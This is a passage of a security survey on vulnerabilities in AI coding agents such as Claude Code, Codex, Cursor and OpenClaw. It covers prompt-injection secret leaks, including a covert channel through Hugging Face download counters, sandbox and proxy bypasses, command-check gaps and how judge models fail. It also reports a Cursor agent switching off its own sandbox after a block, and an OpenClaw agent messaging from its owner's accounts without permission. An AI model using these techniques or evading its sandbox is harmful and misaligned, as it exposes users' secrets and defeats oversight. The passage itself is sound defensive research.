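Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their default configurations on their vendors' own repositories. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the one before.

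The first involved an option of a Git command. Claude Code's 23 checks for command injection treated the option as harmless text, but Git treated its value as the path of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the shell, Meged got secrets out through read commands that Claude Code approved automatically.

The last flaw, CVE-2026-54316, involved Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had approved some websites in advance, including Hugging Face, where people share AI models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the approval covered every page on the site, and anyone can publish there. Hugging Face also publicly shows how many times people have downloaded a file.

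An attacker could use these counters to receive data. Suppose an attacker publishes 16 files, one for each hexadecimal digit (0 to 9 and a to f). If the agent downloads the file for "7", that file's counter goes up by one, and the attacker learns a digit without receiving a message from the agent. With enough downloads, the attacker can reconstruct a whole key, but also needs some way to mark the order of the digits. The agent contacts only an approved website and changes nothing on the runner.

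The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163, which fixed it. GitLab's notice gives it a severity score of 6.5, and OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives it 6.0. A medium score seems fair for an ordinary laptop session, where a user might notice a long series of odd downloads, but the risk is higher in an unattended workflow.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism in all these cases. One part of the harness approves a command because it looks safe, and another publishes the output by default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," Meged says. Novee also learned from each of Anthropic's patches where the limit of "safe" now was, and so where to look next.

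Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the programs it started, but those programs could still read them from Gemini CLI's own process through `/proc`, the same Linux feature that Microsoft used against Claude Code. Google redesigned the tool's trust model in response. A Codex workflow ran the agent twice in the same folder, with more permissions the second time. An attacker could get the first run to write instructions into a file that the second run trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs.

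Accounts differ on how much Meged took. Witts writes that the attacks stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories, while Help Net Security reports this only of Anthropic's. All three vendors have patched the flaws.

### Browsers inside coding tools

Coding tools increasingly include a browser so the agent can preview a web page it is working on. In late October 2026, Help Net Security reported on Forever Security's tests of five such browsers. In Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop, a single file from a hostile project could read the rest of the disk, including keys, once the user opened it. Codex and Visual Studio Code had no fix as of 29 October. GitHub has fixed a flaw in Copilot that let a page show a false address above a fake login form.

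Anthropic declined Forever's report on Claude Desktop but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* describes Noma's attack, which hid a script in a file that looked like a report on a project's tests. The preview normally blocked scripts but let them run in files larger than 256 KB. Noma also got around Anthropic's first patch. Version 1.30096.1 has the complete fix.

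### What a stolen key opens

An attacker can use a stolen API key to run models at the owner's expense. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that an Anthropic key can also give access to a team's files.

Anthropic lets customers group their keys in workspaces, and uploaded files belong to the workspace, not to the key that uploaded them. To test this, the researchers created a workspace with two keys and uploaded a file. They could not download it, because users can download only files that Claude's tools have created. So they asked Claude to copy the file with its code execution tool, and they could download the copy, which had the same contents.

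A thief with one developer's key could therefore read files that colleagues had uploaded with other keys, delete files, add false ones or fill the workspace's 100 GB of storage. Donenfeld and Vanunu think the download rule was a design choice and not a security barrier, since anyone who uploads a file normally has the original. That makes sense as long as only team members hold keys. For a developer who works alone and stores no files with Anthropic, a stolen key mostly costs money, though work may also stop if the account reaches its spending limit.

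Other secrets open other doors, so the owner has different things to check after a leak.

| Leaked secret | What a thief can do | What to check besides replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API key | Use models at the owner's expense; read and change workspace files | Usage records and workspace files |
| OpenClaw gateway token | Change the agent's settings and run commands on its machine | Sandbox and approval settings, and every other key on the machine |
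| GitHub token from a workflow | With write access, change the project's code and workflows | Recent changes and releases, and every other secret the workflow held |
| Messaging bot token | Act as the bot | The bot's recent messages and settings |

### Replacing the key

Installing a patch stops a tool from leaking the key again, but a stolen copy keeps working until the owner revokes the key with the service that issued it. Users can easily miss this because the notices mostly cover updating. NVD's entry for CVE-2026-21852 says that users with automatic updates already have the fix and advises others to install it, but doesn't mention replacing keys. GitLab's solution for CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw is to upgrade, while Hive Pro, a security company, also tells users to rotate exposed credentials.

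Rotating a key means creating a new one, entering it in every program that used the old one and then revoking the old one. If a thief may already have the key, the owner should revoke it first, even though some programs will stop working until they get the new one. Deleting a key from a public project's files is not enough, because Git keeps earlier versions and other people may have copied them.

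Owners often can't tell whether anyone took a key. Claude Code users whose key went to the wrong server saw only a normal trust dialog, and in Novee's last attack the only traces outside the runner were a few extra downloads on a public website. Replacing a key after any exposure is therefore safer than waiting for signs of misuse, and it usually takes only a few minutes.

Responding to a leaked key takes longer when many programs share it. Microsoft advises using a separate key for each workflow and environment, with only the permissions it needs. The owner can then revoke one key without stopping everything else, and unusual use is easier to spot. Microsoft suggests alerts for requests from new network addresses, sudden jumps in traffic and calls to functions the workflow has never used.

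## Which kinds of flaw recur, and how often?

Most published flaws in agent tools are of kinds that developers knew about long before language models could run shell commands. For example, a program accepts a request without checking who sent it, or follows a file path without checking where it leads. The proportions vary by product. In OpenClaw, access control failures far outnumber misread commands, while in Claude Code and Cursor the largest group of flaws is labelled "injection", a term that covers several different mistakes.

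### Three counts of OpenClaw's flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the program that contained the flaw. The gateway had 121 (25.7%), of which 54 were rated high or critical in severity, more than for any other part. The adapters for messaging services, called channels, had 119 (25.3%). The command check had 77 (16.4%), and the code that carries out the model's tool requests had 69 (14.7%). Only 11 (2.3%) concern the text the model reads.

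OpenClaw had 15 channel adapters, each with its own check on whose messages the agent should obey. Suwansathit and colleagues trace the channel advisories to one recurring mistake in these checks, which identified people by details that a sender can change on the messaging platform. If an owner's list of permitted people uses display names, a stranger can get the agent to obey them by adopting a name on the list.

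In an early snapshot of 190 advisories, taken in February, the command check was the largest category, with 46 (24.2%). Of the 280 advisories added later, only 31 concerned the command check, while 165 concerned the gateway or the channels. This raised the command check's count to 77 but lowered its share to 16.4%. The lower share doesn't show that the check became safer, because researchers may have turned to parts of the program that nobody had examined yet.

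A blog post, flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), sorts 119 OpenClaw advisories from early May by what went wrong:

- 47 concern misplaced trust in a message, a sender or a connection. In CVE-2026-22172, the gateway accepted whatever permissions the caller claimed to have.
- 41 concern what a caller who had already logged in was allowed to do. Here too, OpenClaw typically relied on the caller's own statement of its permissions.
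- 18 involve text that ended up inside a command.
- 10 involve network services that required no login.
- 3 involve the model itself.

The post is a polemic and gives no detailed method, but its figure of 15% for command injection is close to the 16.4% that Suwansathit and colleagues found for the command check. It also gives a plausible reason why access flaws recurred. OpenClaw's developers could fix a bad command once, but they wrote the permission checks for each new messaging service by hand and repeated the same mistakes.

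Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email, ...*, counted complaints instead of advisories. They collected more than 25,000 posts, dated January to July 2026, from 13 Reddit forums. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept the 162 that described a concrete security concern. They also took 358 security-tagged issues from OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept 180. Two annotators then assigned CWE types to each report, and a third settled disagreements.

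Akhond and colleagues counted 521 weakness labels of 59 types. Access control accounts for 35.3% of the labels, exposure of sensitive data for 18.4%, injection for 16.7%, and unsafe execution, mostly of third-party skills and plugins, for 11.7%. Poorly protected passwords and keys are a separate category, at 6.7%, so about a quarter of all labels concern data or credentials that could leak.

These shares lean towards what Reddit users notice. Reddit posts made up fewer than half of the reports but received 63% of the labels, because each post received about two labels and each GitHub issue about one. Many of the posts describe how somebody set up OpenClaw. One mentions an open gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted credentials and missing logs, each of which counts as a weakness. In another, which mentions no attacker, an agent began sending messages from the owner's Discord and Instagram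 accounts without permission. Akhond and colleagues state that a label means only that a report contains evidence of a weakness, not that they confirmed anyone could exploit it.

The three counts cover different material, but in each, most of OpenClaw's problems concern who may instruct the agent and what it may access. A sizeable minority are quoting and parsing errors that let commands bypass OpenClaw's allowlist.

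### Counts that cover several products

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues searched the GitHub Advisory Database for words such as "llm", "claude", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 (*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, 2026). The most common weakness types were code injection (CWE-94, 24 advisories), command injection (CWE-77, 22) and unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502, 22). Deserialisation rebuilds objects from saved text, and LangChain could reveal secrets at this step.

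Shifat and colleagues found no new type of weakness specific to language models, but a tally of labels from the CWE catalogue can hardly reveal a type that the catalogue lacks. So they also took a random sample of 100 advisories, after removing those for unrelated software, and labelled them with a list of ten risks for applications that use language models, published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Supply chain risks, such as compromised packages or models, applied to 44% of the sample, excessive agency (too much permission or autonomy) to 20% and prompt injection to 18%. More than a third of the advisories fitted several categories. An advisory's CWE label may therefore describe the faulty line of code correctly but omit the planted text that would trigger it.

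The study covers all kinds of software built around language models, including libraries and servers that run models, so its shares don't apply directly to coding agents. Lists of CVEs by product are more useful for coding agents.

An aggregator page, *claude-code — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, lists 29 CVEs published between June 2025 and June 2026. Two concern Claude Desktop. Of the other 27, nine have an injection label (CWE-77, CWE-78 or CWE-94), seven have a label for mishandled paths or links, and three have the general label for poor input validation (CWE-20). The remaining eight each have a different label.

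The same aggregator's page for Cursor, *cursor — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, gives a total of 33 entries and shows 30. Of those 30, ten are labeled as injection, six concern paths, links or letter case in file names, six concern access control, and eight concern other things.

Codex has at least four CVEs, each with a different cause. Two, described earlier, involved ripgrep's options (CVE-2025-54558) and a project that redirected Codex to the project's own settings folder (CVE-2025-61260). The third, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532*, was a sandbox flaw that let a folder chosen by the model set the sandbox's boundary. It was fixed in version 0.39.0. The fourth (CVE-2026-19591) came out of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative. According to the Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*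 (2026), Codex mishandled special characters in the arguments of Git commands, so opening a malicious folder could run an attacker's code.

About a third of the CVEs in both Claude Code's and Cursor's lists are labeled as injection, but the underlying flaws differ. Of Claude Code's nine injection flaws, five are misread commands, two let a project run code before the trust dialog, one involved a hostile Git email setting, and one was the overly broad list of safe commands. Six of Cursor's ten concern the way it adds or starts MCP servers. "Injection" describes the last step, in which an attacker's command runs, but gives little information about which safeguard failed. The labels are also inconsistent within one product. Anthropic described the `echo` and `rg` flaws in nearly the same words, yet one is CWE-78 and the other CWE-94.

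Other collections count different things. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in systems that use language models. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) cites a catalogue by Shen and colleagues of 221 vulnerabilities in 50 agent applications. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. These totals can't be meaningfully added, because the collections overlap and one includes accidents as well as flaws.

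### The same mistake in different products

Different companies have repeatedly made the same mistake. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) lists attacks through settings and configuration files in GitHub Copilot, Zed, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers found eight Git flaws in seven coding agents, four of which had no patch when the researchers published them. Cursor's CVE-2026-50548, from June 2026, let an agent escape the sandbox through a working folder the agent controlled. It resembles the Codex sandbox flaw from nine months earlier.

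Flaws also recur in the browsers built into coding tools. Ordinary browsers enforce three rules: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows. Help Net Security reports that all five coding tools tested by Forever Security had loosened their browsers' restrictions so that the agent could preview projects or read open pages, and that each tool broke one of these rules.

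OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had almost the same flaw as mcp-remote, which passed a login address from a remote server to PowerShell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that OpenCode did this until September 2026. Its developers began checking that the login address was a web address, but Pillar Security, which found the flaw, says the fix that mattered was updating the library that passed the address on. JFrog had found the same thing in mcp-remote.

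The table sorts the flaws by the assumption that failed and includes two that this report has not yet described. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), Claude Code decided whether a file was inside the project by comparing the beginnings of paths, so a check for `/work/app` would also have accepted `/work/app-old`. *CVE-2025-64106*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw in links that install an MCP server in Cursor. A crafted link could bypass the usual warning and hide the command the user was accepting.

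| Class | Example | Broken assumption | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread command | CVE-2025-66032 (Claude Code) | The check reads a line as the shell does | Approve only known safe forms |
| Overly broad safe list | CVE-2025-55284 (Claude Code) | A command that only reads can't leak data | Shorten the list |
| Unresolved path | CVE-2025-54794 (Claude Code) | A path that looks right leads to the right place | Find the real location, then compare |
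| Misleading prompt | CVE-2025-64106 (Cursor) | The user sees what will run | Show the real command or file |
| Outdated approval | CVE-2025-54136 (Cursor) | An approved name keeps its meaning | Ask again after any change |
| Agent edits its own rules | CVE-2025-54135 (Cursor) | Only the user changes settings | Require consent for settings files |
| Project settings obeyed too early | CVE-2025-59536 (Claude Code) | A project's settings are the user's own | Wait until the user trusts the project |
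| Key sent to an attacker's address | CVE-2026-25253 (OpenClaw) | The configured server belongs to the user | Restrict or confirm the address |
| Unchecked caller | CVE-2026-22172 (OpenClaw) | Callers are honest about their permissions | Tie permissions to the login |
| Sandbox set by the model | CVE-2025-59532 (Codex) | The agent's working folder is a safe boundary | Let the user's choice set the boundary |

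### What a count of advisories measures

An advisory exists because somebody looked for a flaw, reported it and got it published, and OpenClaw's numbers reflect all three steps. Its first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit in the weeks after the project became famous. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still merging patches for the first wave. On 17 April, two days after Suwansathit and colleagues closed their corpus, 39 advisories appeared at once. flyingpenguin infers from the credits that one person found them with an automated tool. If so, a single tool run could noticeably change each flaw type's share in a study of this size.

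Codex's few CVEs are weak evidence that it is safer than Cursor or Claude Code. Codex also had the plugin flaw, the Git flaws and the built-in browser flaw that researchers found in several tools. Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own in Berlin in 2026 demonstrated flaws in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and that several attempts against Codex and Claude Code used flaws the vendor already knew about. Public counts therefore don't yet include some flaws that vendors know about.

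Counts of published vulnerabilities leave out some flaws. OpenCode's developers fixed one without an advisory or a CVE, although Pillar Security rated it 9.8. The share left out may be large in software generally. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running tally of vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in other people's open-source projects. By 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 of them, which had received 733 CVEs and GitHub advisories in total. At most about 14% of the disclosed flaws would therefore appear in a public database.

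One cause can also produce many entries. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the command check advisories in OpenClaw to a single premise, that a program can tell what a command does by analysing its text. Claude Code could read a file through a symbolic link even when the user had forbidden access to that file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) reported this in October 2025, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes essentially the same weakness four months later. Counting by cause instead of by CVE would reduce these two flaws to one. GitLab's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025) contains only a note that it duplicates another advisory, but it could be counted by mistake.

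Even the totals for one product depend on the list. vuln.today's *Claude Code* has 25 CVEs, the aggregator's list has 29, and the tracker RadicalNotion.AI's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* had 34 in November 2026. The first two share only 22 entries. RadicalNotion.AI also files Cursor under two vendor names, with 19 records in *anysphere cursor Vulnerabilities* and 23 in *cursor Vulnerabilities*, so a search for one name can miss records under the other. For OpenClaw, Li and colleagues found that public trackers had just over 100 advisories and just over 10 CVEs by April 2026, while other summaries had far higher totals because they used different rules.

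These are also counts, not rates. Judging whether one tool is safer than another requires knowing, among other things, how many people tested each one and for how long, which an advisory database doesn't record.

### Evidence of real attacks

Nearly all the flaws in this survey are known from researchers' demonstrations. The best public record of confirmed attacks is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that CISA has evidence attackers have used. RadicalNotion.AI's pages show no Claude Code or Cursor flaw in the catalogue.

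CISA has added flaws in Langflow, a program for building agents, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog at least twice. In March it added CVE-2026-33017, which scored 9.3 (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). Langflow accepted Python code through a public web endpoint and ran it without requiring a login or using a sandbox. In August CISA added CVE-2026-9198, which also allowed code execution without a login (ThaiCERT, 2026, *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV*). This second flaw affected versions up to 1.10.0, including 1.9.0, which had fixed CVE-2026-33017.

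Attackers probably targeted Langflow because it can run as a server that anyone on the internet can reach. They could search for exposed servers and attack them directly, without needing a developer to open a project or a model to follow planted instructions.

The catalogue is a poor guide to attacks on coding agents, because an agent that runs an attacker's command on a laptop does so under the developer's own account, and the result may look like ordinary work. Trackers also differ on how much attack code is public. RadicalNotion.AI counts three Claude Code flaws with a known public exploit, while vuln.today marks ten of its entries as having a proof of concept. vuln.today also lists EPSS scores, which estimate the probability that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. The highest for Claude Code is 0.7%, and most are 0.1% or lower.

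Criminals have attacked users of agent tools, mostly without having to bypass a command check. The largest known case is ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed malicious skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. In early February 2026 the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%. According to flyingpenguin, Koi traced 335 of them to this campaign, which mainly delivered a program that steals data from Macs. Li and colleagues put the later total at 1,184. Suwansathit and colleagues found that one malicious skill they examined never went through OpenClaw's command check, because its instructions acted through the model. CVE counts miss most of these attacks because the skills abused a marketplace that let almost anyone publish.

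Attackers also target badly configured installations. According to flyingpenguin, the security-rating company SecurityScorecard had found 42,900 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet by 9 February, and 15,200 of them had a flaw that let strangers run code. These figures count exposed installations, not break-ins. But some data-stealing programs now look for OpenClaw's configuration files, so criminals evidently expect to find keys there.

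In October 2026 OpenCode confirmed a breach of its Console, a service that lets teams share access to models. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack hit an older system and exposed the provider keys users had stored there. No check on the users' own computers could have protected the keys, because they leaked from a company's server.

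## Can a command check be made reliable, and what helps when it fails?

No published command check is reliable against an attacker who can choose how to word a command. Some designs fail much less often than others, and they also differ in how much harmless work they interrupt. Since every design lets some harmful commands through, the damage also depends on what a command can access once it runs.

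### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist is fast and predictable, and anyone can read it. It also blocks a listed command when a tired user would have clicked "yes". This makes it useful against the model's own mistakes, which usually involve common commands. It is less useful against an attacker, who can look for an uncommon command that does the same thing as a blocked one.

Chen and Lin reported in June 2026 that 69.0% to 98.6% of real denylists had gaps, depending on the kind of file operation. The gaps exist because the people who write these lists overlook little-known programs and leave out programs with several uses, since blocking those would get in the way of ordinary work. To block file reading completely on a standard Debian Linux system, a denylist would need 217 more commands on average, and newly installed software can add more commands to block.

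The measure is strict because a single overlooked command counts as a failure and because Chen and Lin infer each list's purpose from its rules. A user who denies the usual deletion command may only want to prevent accidental deletions by the agent, and the rule may be good enough for that.

Vendors have trouble with such lists too. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run any code, such as shells. Users can't approve these in advance with an allow rule, so the commands always go to the model that acts as judge. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted at least one such program that comes with every common Linux system, and they reported this to Anthropic.

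An allowlist fails more safely, but its entries still have to be narrow. Codex's list of safe commands included `git show`, which normally displays a saved change to the code. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a Pillar Security report, explains that Codex judged the command by its name, although some Git options and settings make it do more than display changes. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

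Cohen and colleagues argue that a check has to consider the exact command, including its arguments, the folder it runs in and the settings that apply there. An allowlist built that way would be much safer, but it would match far fewer commands and so produce many more approval prompts.

### Why a permitted interpreter defeats any list

Suppose a user has allowed the interpreter `python`, and the model proposes `python report.py`. The check has only the names of the program and the file, but the instructions inside the file could delete the project or send the user's keys to a server. A denylist that forbids every deletion command wouldn't help, because no deletion command appears in the line.

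The agent can often edit the file as well, even after a user has read and approved it.

Reading the script as part of the check would help a little. But a script can load other files or download its instructions while it runs, and no method can always predict from a program's text what it will do. Banning interpreters isn't practical either, because test runners, build tools and package installers all run code from files, and a coding agent needs them to check its own work.

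### Parsing the command and refusing the rest

A stricter check parses the command as the shell would and refuses whatever it can't parse. This prevents many of the misreadings described earlier, because the parser finds commands hidden inside others and the refusal covers spellings the developers never considered. OpenClaw's fix for line continuations works this way.

However, the parser has to agree with the shell exactly, and none of the eight agents in Li's comparison achieved this. A harness could keep the shell from parsing the command again by starting the program directly with the words from its own parser. It would then have to do without pipes, redirection and other shell features that developers use constantly, or implement them itself.

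Even a perfect parser needs separate rules for each program's options, and it does not examine the scripts that interpreters run. Each command line the check refuses also normally adds an approval prompt.

### A second model as judge

A model can take the user's request into account, which no list does. Deleting a folder may be fine if the user asked for a clean-up and wrong if they asked for a bug fix.

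gu-log (2026), a blog, summarises Anthropic's account of the judge in Claude Code's auto mode. It has more than 20 default rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security settings, crossing into systems that aren't the user's, and avoiding review or affecting other people. Users can specify which websites, code repositories and storage count as their own. By default, only the current repository does.

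The judge works in two stages. According to gu-log, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of overstepping ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but let through 17% of overstepping actions, though that 17% is uncertain because it rests on only 52 examples. The second stage also raised the share of synthetic data thefts that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%. Anthropic thus accepted more missed attacks in order to block fewer harmless actions. That trade is defensible because people who are interrupted too often switch the checks off.

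Backslash Security, a security company, praises the judge because it never tires and compares every action with what the user wanted. But Anthropic's judge doesn't receive file contents, so when an agent runs a script that came with the project, the judge presumably has little information beyond the file's name.

### CARE

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, published in July, combine these designs in one check that runs before each command.

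1. CARE rewrites the command in a standard form without running any of it. It removes wrappers, undoes quoting tricks and decodes encoded text.
2. It parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. They cover the command's structure, the type of program and its options, the files it touches, and its resemblance to 139 known dangerous patterns. The structure score has a weight of 0.1 in the total and the others 0.3 each.
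3. It allows commands with a total below 0.15 and denies those at 0.35 or above. In between, it denies a command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise asks a language model, which is told to deny when in doubt.

The file score is low for reading a system file, high for writing to one, and always high for accessing a file that holds secrets. When the parser fails, CARE immediately denies only commands that still show signs of high risk, which is more lenient than denying every command it can't parse.

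Liu and colleagues tested CARE and several other guards on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 harmless. Dangerous commands are far rarer in daily work, so the paper also gives an example in which only 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous. The last column of the table applies that example to each guard.

| Guard | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked per 10,000 |
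|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Four-layer check designed for OpenClaw | 57.3% | 0.3% | about 30 |
| Language model as sole judge | 67.3% | 11.3% | about 1,100 |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.3% | 45.9% | about 4,500 |
| CARE without its model | 75.9% | 1.8% | about 180 |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | about 90 |

In the example, CARE stops 76 of the 100 dangerous commands. It also blocks about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous commands. At 0.10 instead of 0.15, CARE's fixed rules catch 96.8% of them but block 23.1% of the harmless ones.

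CARE was fast, averaging 2.32 milliseconds per command, because it consulted the language model for only 23 of the 549 commands. The model added little, allowing three harmless file transfers that the rules would have blocked, too few to be statistically significant.

CARE did worse on unfamiliar material, blocking between 8% and 13% of the harmless commands in three other collections of attacks and harmless commands. Liu and colleagues also had a model write 600 attack commands and ran them in a container. Without a guard, 74.8% succeeded. CARE's fixed rules reduced this to 37.3%, but with the language model switched on, 52.5% succeeded, because the model approved commands that the rules had flagged. The same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had written the attacks, and Liu and colleagues think this may be why it approved them. If so, vendors that use one family of models for both the agent and the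 judge have reason to test for the same effect.

CARE isn't given the user's request and judges one command at a time, so an attacker can download a file in one step, mark it as a program in another and run it in a third. Because CARE's code is public, an attacker could also try different wordings until one scored low enough. The test commands were not written that way, so the miss rate against such an attacker would probably be well above 24%. Liu and colleagues themselves call CARE "partial risk reduction rather than complete containment" and say that a sandbox remains necessary.

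### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox limits what a program can do, whatever the text of the command. If the operating system blocks a process from writing outside the project, it blocks the write whether it comes from an oddly spelled command or from inside a Python script. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code's sandbox restriction "holds regardless of what the command tries to do". This is the main advantage over command checks, none of which can handle an interpreter.

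Anthropic explains that a sandbox needs to limit access to both files and the network. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys. An agent with unrestricted file access could change something outside the sandbox and get network access that way.

How much a sandbox covers depends on the product. In Claude Code, it covers shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, the agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do hooks and local MCP servers. A user who hides a file from sandboxed commands must also write a permission rule to block the file-reading tool from it. According to the Vermont guide, the sandbox doesn't run on native Windows.

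OpenClaw can run commands in containers, but how well this isolates them depends on how the container software is set up. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw itself never enforced the isolation. The agent's own requests determined some of the container's settings, such as which folders on the computer it could reach. They count 39 advisories on the container boundary, two critical and 14 high in severity.

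Containers have weaknesses of their own. Rashidi cites CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc that let a crafted container reach the host's files. Many systems use runc to start containers. Rashidi also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models could find and exploit known weaknesses that researchers had deliberately built into containers.

Other designs in Rashidi's survey make actions reversible. One groups an agent's actions into units that the system can undo, and its developers report that every rollback in their own tests succeeded. Rollback could repair a damaged project, but it can't undo the leak of an API key.

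### An empty list that allowed everything

Claude Code's sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested address against a list of permitted sites. A user who wants no network access can leave the list empty. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the network limit didn't work properly when the list was empty, so code in the sandbox could contact outside servers. A user who had permitted a single site was better protected than one who had permitted none.

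The fault was in sandbox-runtime, the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the fix, version 0.0.16, to 26 November 2025, about five weeks after the sandbox became generally available. The CVE names the package and not Claude Code, and the researcher Aonan Guan argues that affected teams therefore had no way to learn that their sandbox had been off.

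GitLab scores the flaw at 2.3 and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) scores it at 1.8, under different versions of CVSS. Both scores are low, partly because they rate the attack as requiring high privileges. That rating is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a sandbox, which is to contain code that an attacker may already control. The sandbox failed completely for users who relied on it to keep data on the machine.

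Guan found another way through the same proxy. This bypass worked when the user had permitted every address under a domain. Many operating system functions treat a null character, which is invisible, as the end of a text. An attacker could put one between their own server's address and the permitted domain. The proxy approved the whole address because it ended with the permitted domain, but the operating system ignored everything after the null character and connected to the attacker's server. The same kind of mismatch lets commands past a check, but here it occurred in the part of the system that should contain the damage.

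Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found the flaw itself and fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.88, released on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report. Guan gives 2.1.90 as the first fixed version. According to Penligent's *Claude Code Sandbox Bypass, When Agent Egress Becomes the Exfil Path*, the fix rejects addresses that contain invalid characters and converts the rest to a standard form, so that the proxy checks the same address the system will contact.

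Even a proxy without bugs has limits. Anthropic says its proxy allows or blocks requests by site name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. It therefore treats an upload of stolen data to a stranger's account on a permitted site like any other upload there. The flaw that could leak a key through Hugging Face download counters involved the same gap in a different tool. Elad Meged of Novee Security told Help Net Security that the attack needed "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs".

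### Programs outside the sandbox

On 20 July 2026 Pillar Security published seven findings on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. Cohen and colleagues report that in almost every case the agent stayed within its limits and wrote a file, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or trusted its contents.

One of the Cursor flaws involved a virtual environment, a folder in which a Python project keeps its own interpreter and packages. The agent could change files in the project, including that interpreter. Cursor's Python extension ran outside the sandbox and started the interpreter when it looked for available versions of Python. Any code the agent had put there ran with the user's full rights. The fix has the identifier GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c.

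In another Cursor flaw, the sandbox rules protected Git's settings folder only under its usual name, `.git`, but Git can use a folder with another name. The agent could write settings in such a folder that made Cursor's Git extension start a program. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0, which also stopped Cursor from running Claude Code hooks that the agent had written.

Docker, which many developers use to run containers, relies on a background service with extensive rights that takes requests from other programs on the machine. Sandboxed agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach this service and have it do things that the sandbox stopped them from doing directly. Cohen and colleagues list the flaw as fixed, under GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc.

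They also criticise sandboxes that permit everything except a list of forbidden operations, since an operating system has too many services for such a list to be complete. Command denylists have the same problem. Google still has not announced a fix for the two reports on Antigravity, which it accepted as valid but considered difficult to exploit. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched their products while Google downgraded its two reports.

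Pillar sells software that watches for these hand-overs between an agent and the rest of the machine, so it has an interest in calling sandboxes insufficient. But the vendors' fixes show that the flaws were real. Cohen and colleagues suggest that tools run helper programs under the same limits as the agent and ask the user before the agent changes any file that can start a program.

An agent may also be able to turn off its own sandbox, which leaves the approval prompt as the only protection. Help Net Security describes a test by Forever Security in which a web page showed a harmless-looking button with a hidden command for Cursor's agent. The agent asked to run the command, and the user approved it with one key. The sandbox blocked the command, but the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The command then opened the calculator. The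 attack didn't work every time, because it depended on the model's choices. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026.

### Keys the agent can't read

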